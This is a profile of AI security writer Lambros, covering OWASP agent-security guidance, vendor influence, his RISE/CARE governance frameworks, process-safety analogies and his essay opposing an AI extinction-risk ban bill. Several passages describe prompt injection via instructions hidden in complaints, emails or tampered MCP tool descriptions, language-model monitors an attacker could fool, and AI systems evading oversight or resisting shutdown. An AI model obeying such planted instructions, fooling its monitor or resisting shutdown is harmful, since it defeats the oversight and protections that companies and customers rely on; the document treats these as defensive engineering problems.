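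The report's section on governance, the part closest to Lambros's stated role, covers 42 laws and other regulatory instruments in 10 jurisdictions. Deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. The EU's rules for financial firms allow four hours to report a major incident, while California's law on advanced AI models allows 15 days. A company covered by several of these rules has to know almost immediately what its agents did, which requires good logs. Many companies are not close to being able to do this. The report cites IBM data in which only 37% of organisations had a policy for detecting AI tools that staff use without permission.

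Lambros's remaining OWASP credit is on the AI Exchange, an openly edited guide to AI security with its own leadership. The guide lists him among 83 contributors and credits him with substantial input on various subjects. It also credits him and three others with work on a framework for accepting risk, a problem he had already covered in *The CISO Evolution*.

### When vendors help write the standards

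Zenity has a commercial interest in this work. It advertised for a marketer to define its "strategic presence" in OWASP, NIST and other communities that "influence buyers". Its funding announcement, Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026), cites its contributions to OWASP's lists as a sign that it helps shape standards. Lambros has also written an article for Zenity's website on how the company's product implements the LLM list he co-leads.

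This could affect the guidance even if everyone acts honestly. People who work on attacks against agents may rank those attacks higher than others would, and a high ranking gives customers a reason to buy protection. Excessive agency, the risk that rose to third place, is close to what Zenity sells protection against. When OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced the new list to the press, Bargury welcomed the change on Zenity's behalf and said it "tells enterprises where to start."

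There are good reasons not to read too much into that example. The incident data supported the higher ranking, and the main advice, to remove unnecessary tools and permissions, doesn't require a new product. OWASP's process also makes it hard for one company to shape a document to its advantage. Competitors such as Palo Alto Networks take part, reviewers from public institutions see the drafts, and banks and other likely customers can object. Excluding vendors would also exclude many of the people who study these attacks.

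Open review is less effective against a bias that the vendors share. Zenity and Palo Alto Networks may disagree about which product is best, but both gain if companies see AI agents as an urgent security problem. The incident data is a useful check because it comes from public records, but it has only a quarter of the weight. Breaking down the vote by employer type would show whether vendors' staff rank the risks differently from everyone else.

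Readers also need to know who pays the authors. The AI Exchange asks contributors to disclose their connection to any tool or article they cite, and OWASP's profile of Lambros names Zenity in its first sentence. The December 2025 press release identified him only with RockCyber, although according to Stackforce's dates he was also advising Enkrypt AI, another company that sells AI security, at the time.

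## What does he argue about governing AI and about its dangers?

The best guide to Lambros's own views is RockCyber Musings, his free newsletter on Substack, since OWASP's documents combine the views of many people. The newsletter comes out about twice a week and had reached 172 issues by late November 2026, according to the *RockCyber Musings* entry in Reletter, a newsletter directory. One issue each week is a roundup of AI security news with "Top 10" in its title, though it often has eleven stories. The other is usually an essay that applies an idea from engineering, finance or statistics to AI.

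In his summary of a typical essay from October 2026, on RockCyber's website, Lambros argues that AI has moved the bottleneck to the people who check its work. He promises "queue math" on what happens when a finance chief cuts one of these reviewers. Suppose 40 changes arrive on an average day and each reviewer can check ten. Five reviewers can check 50, which leaves room for a busy day. If the team is cut to four, it can check only 40, so every busy day adds to a backlog that the team can't reliably clear.

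### RISE and CARE

Lambros sells two AI frameworks, which he designed as a pair. He discussed them in Techstrong TV's *RISE and CARE* (2025) as a remedy for boards that tell executives to "AI all the things" without a strategy. RISE (Research, Implement, Sustain, Evaluate) covers strategy, including what a company wants from an AI system and how much the system may do alone. CARE (Create, Adapt, Run, Evolve) covers the policies and security controls around the system. RockCyber's current version of CARE has 87 controls and a "maturity gate" for each level of autonomy, so a company must show that its controls are good enough before it gives an agent more freedom.

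An imaginary online furniture shop that wants an agent to handle refunds could apply the phases roughly as RockCyber's *AI SERVICES* defines them. In the Research phase, the shop finds that customers wait four days for a refund, and it sets a target of one day with no more than 1% of refunds paid in error. In Create, the matching CARE phase, the shop makes its head of customer service answerable for the agent and writes a rule that the agent may never change a customer's bank details.

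During Implement, staff connect the agent to the order records and payment system, but it only drafts refunds, which an employee then sends. Under Adapt, they fit the general rules to this agent by giving it its own login and recording everything it does.

The shop reaches the gate when it wants the agent to pay refunds of up to $50 by itself. RockCyber says CARE scores controls "on evidence instead of assertion", so a written policy with a $50 limit shouldn't be enough. Somebody has to try a $60 refund and confirm that the payment system rejects it. The agent then works alone within that limit while staff monitor its results (Sustain) and keep up the daily checks (Run). Six months later, the shop compares waiting times and errors with its targets (Evaluate). If the results are good, it can strengthen the controls (Evolve) and raise the limit to $200; otherwise, the agent goes back to drafting.

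The gate is the most useful part because it ties an agent's permissions to tested controls. But an agent's good record with honest customers is little evidence of what it will do when a dishonest one hides an instruction in a complaint, so the evidence has to include how it responds to attacks.

OWASP has a similar scheme. Under it, a company that gives an agent more freedom than its governance can support should either add controls or cut the agent's permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. This is only weak support for CARE, because the scheme comes from the OWASP report whose governance track Lambros co-led.

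No one outside the firm seems to have published an evaluation of either framework. In the article that introduced them, RockCyber called them "proven methodologies" but gave no results from clients. It promised visible benefits within 90 days and a full rollout in six to seven months, with a core team of three to five people.

Lambros regards human approval of agents' actions as a weak safeguard because people can't keep up with the number of decisions agents make. In a 2025 podcast interview, Yippee KI-AI's *How to Tame Your Agentic AI*, he said that "we need AI to govern AI" and described a pair of systems named after Janus, the two-faced Roman god. A flexible agent does the work, and a second system monitors it. The monitor is as deterministic as possible, meaning that it gives the same verdict on the same facts. At the furniture shop, it could block any refund larger than what the customer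 paid.

By September 2026 he was warning that AI models used as approvers let bad actions through too, and he favoured a "budget control", presumably a cap on what an agent may spend or do. His warning is compatible with the Janus idea if the monitor follows fixed rules, but it is a problem for the idea if the monitor is another language model, which an attacker could also fool.

### Lessons from process safety

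In at least three essays in the autumn of 2026, Lambros borrowed from process safety, the engineering discipline that prevents fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants such as refineries, though his job at the gas company wasn't in plant engineering.

*What Security Evidence Survives a Model Swap?*, from November, opens by asking whether a company's next change of AI model is a "replacement in kind", the term in US process safety rules for a replacement that meets the original design specification. A technician can swap a worn pump for another with the same materials, capacity and pressure rating. If the new pump's seal is made of a different material, the plant must treat the swap as a change, even if the pump fits the same bolts. Before the pump runs, someone must write down the technical reason for the change, work out its effect on safety, update the operating instructions and get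 approval.

The 1974 disaster at Flixborough, a chemical plant in England, shows why engineers are strict about this. Workers had removed a faulty reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, without a proper engineering check. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people.

A new language model can also take the old one's place, since both take in and return text, but nobody has a complete specification of how the old one behaved. The new model may be more likely to follow an instruction in a customer's email, even if it performs better on average. Lambros adds that a company's cloud provider "may have already made the call", because a customer who never set an upgrade policy can get a new version automatically. A company therefore has to find out who controls the version before it can review any change.

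Lambros then wants it to go through a register of its security claims and decide whether to reuse, renew, narrow or retire each one. His summary names these four decisions without defining them, but they are easy to apply to the refund agent:

| Claim made with the old model | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system rejects refunds above $50 | Reuse | The limit works the same way whichever model sends the request |
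| Fewer than 1% of planted instructions fool the agent | Renew | The result depends on the model, so the shop must test again |
| The agent handles complaints safely in English, German and Spanish | Narrow | The shop has retested only English |
| Staff can read the agent's reasoning before it pays | Retire | The new model doesn't show its reasoning |

Renewing a claim can take a lot of work. Suppose the shop tries 100 planted instructions on the new model and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, that would still happen 37% of the time. To bring the chance of such a lucky result down to 5%, the shop needs about 299 attempts without a failure:

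$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$$

Even that assumes the test attacks resemble real ones, but a real attacker can keep trying new wording. In another essay, Lambros tells readers to ask of any reported attack success rate what total it is a share of, under what conditions it was measured, and what baseline it is compared with.

His approach gives companies a reason to rely on limits outside the model, which they can reuse with little extra work. The analogy with industrial plants is weaker on speed, because a pump may stay in place for years, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. A slow review also creates a safety risk, because the old model stays in use with all its known weaknesses. Plants have the same problem when a worn part is dangerous, but attackers aren't usually studying that part.

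Lambros also applies the discipline to AI laboratories. Plant engineers sometimes have to switch off, or "bypass", a safety device to work on it. Someone must authorize the bypass, limit how long it lasts and confirm afterwards that the device is back on. In October he argued that the security around AI evaluations, the tests laboratories run on their models, had failed at four leading laboratories. He proposed a bypass certificate with six fields.

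The same essay covers the mathematics of proof tests, the regular checks on devices that sit idle until an emergency. If an alarm fails silently about once in ten years, it will be broken roughly 5% of the time with yearly tests and 0.4% with monthly ones. A laboratory could decide how often to test the alarms on its systems in the same way.

The third essay, from September, is about a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The breach began on 8 July 2026, a day after what Lambros calls OpenAI's "restart". He argues that the restart lacked a gate, a set of checks that someone must complete before an agent runs again, and he takes four such checks from process safety. With these checks, someone would at least have had to decide whether it was safe to continue, though the dates alone don't prove that the checks would have prevented the breach.

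### Stopping one agent and tracing what it read

On 2 November 2026 at 20:32 UTC, GitBook, a company that hosts software documentation, stopped an attacker by disabling every affected service account, a type of login that programs use. This took its service down for 15 hours. Lambros concludes that containing a breach depends on "the smallest identity you can revoke".

If the furniture shop's refund agent shares a login with the checkout and the stock system, cutting off the agent also stops sales. If the agent has its own login, the shop loses only automatic refunds. Lambros also asks who approves shutting down production. The shop should settle that in advance, because the attacker has more time if an employee must first find the chief executive at midnight.

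Small, separate logins only help if the defenders know which ones the attacker controls. An intruder who has been inside for hours may have stolen several logins or created new ones, so a full shutdown can still be the right decision, as it may have been for GitBook. Separate logins also give the company more passwords and keys to protect. They are still worth having, because they let the company choose between a small shutdown and a large one.

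After an AI agent is shut down, investigators need to know what it read. In October 2026 Lambros and Fred Wilmot released the Context Bill of Materials, an open-source tool that records this. It is named after the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Lambros says they built it because "the operator wrote 0.10% of what the model read". At that rate, the company running an agent would have written one of every 1,000 words the agent read. The rest could include emails, documents and descriptions of the tools the agent can use.

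The tool digitally signs descriptions that reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. If someone later adds "send a copy to this address" to a description, the signature no longer matches. But a signature can't show that the original description was harmless, or reveal a change to a tool's code that leaves the description alone. The maker of the email connector in OWASP's report began copying out data through that kind of code change.

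In the 2025 podcast, Lambros had already called for a tamper-proof record, possibly on a blockchain, of what one agent asked another to do and what came back, though he had seen only research papers on the idea, not products. Such records make incidents easier to reconstruct, but they can also contain everything customers wrote to the agent, which gives thieves another source of that data.

### The essay on extinction risk

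Lambros mostly writes about breaches and faulty agents, but he has also worried about electricity. On the podcast he called it the likeliest limit on AI's growth and asked whether homes or data centres would get power first if the grid failed. He is much less worried about human extinction, and in mid-September 2026 he published an essay against what he calls "AI extinction risk panic".

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) had reported an online panic a few days earlier. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had spread widely, and millions of people learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

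In his summary, Lambros mentions the Senate, a ban and jail, so he almost certainly means the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which TechSpot covered in *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) at about the time the essay came out. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Developers of the most advanced AI would have to pause until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then need its approval to deploy a system. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

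In his summary, Lambros claims that the panic bans the safer model, keeps the worse one and "jails the builders". He adds that he "did the math the Senate won't" and that the answer "rounds to couch change", but he doesn't give the inputs there.

The "worse" model could be an older one that stays in use while the pause delays a better-protected successor, or one outside US jurisdiction. In a later essay, Lambros cites a finding by Anthropic's security testers that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, came close to the company's Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A ban wouldn't delete the copies people already have, and it could keep better tools from defenders. That would matter to Lambros, who urges short-staffed security teams to use AI to close basic gaps.

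His calculation presumably resembles the method in *The CISO Evolution*, which multiplies a loss by the change in its probability. Government agencies put a money value on preventing a death, and $10 million is a convenient round figure. With 8 billion people, and counting nobody born later, the result looks like this:

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Value per person | Value for everyone |
|---|---|---|
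| 1 in a billion | $0.01 | $80 million |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $800 trillion |

Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth very little to each person but a large sum to the world. Cutting it by one in 100 is worth several years of the world's economic output. For the total to be trivial, Lambros has to assume either that extinction is extremely unlikely or that the bill would barely reduce the risk. His argument about the worse model supports the second assumption, and it is a serious objection to a ban in one country.

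Supporters of binding limits can answer it by asking for a wider ban. Imagining the Digital Future's essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The researcher who wrote it thinks human extinction could be more likely than not, and argues that other measures may help but can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Such a ban would be much harder to agree on and enforce, but it wouldn't simply hand the lead to another country.

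Their best argument is that nobody can learn from extinction. When a mistake would be permanent, it makes sense to require proof of safety first, as a plant does before starting a dangerous process. Some people in the field agree. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path.

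Lambros has good replies to parts of this. The researchers' odds are personal judgements, not measured frequencies. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But the bill is about later systems than the ones that finding describes. The bill's definition is more open to criticism. AI already outperforms people at many mental tasks, and a developer who faces prison needs to know which of them count.

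His opposition to the bill is consistent with his demands for stricter checks on laboratories, because he treats AI failures as engineering problems that companies can find and fix. Someone who believes that can want restart gates and still think a ban does more harm than good. Newport combines similar views in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, dismissing superintelligence but seeing the Hugging Face attack as a sign of serious and avoidable harm to come if laboratories carry on as they are.

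The positions are harder to reconcile on enforcement. Process safety works partly because the law requires it, and a restart gate does little if the people who want to restart can overrule it. The bill's requirement for federal approval before deployment is fairly close to such a gate. Lambros could support that part and still reject the permanent ban and the prison terms, but he doesn't separate them in his summary.

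Lambros argues that evaluation security failed at four leading laboratories. If he is right, their test results are weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities. That makes a very low estimate of the risk of extinction harder to defend, though it doesn't make extinction likely.
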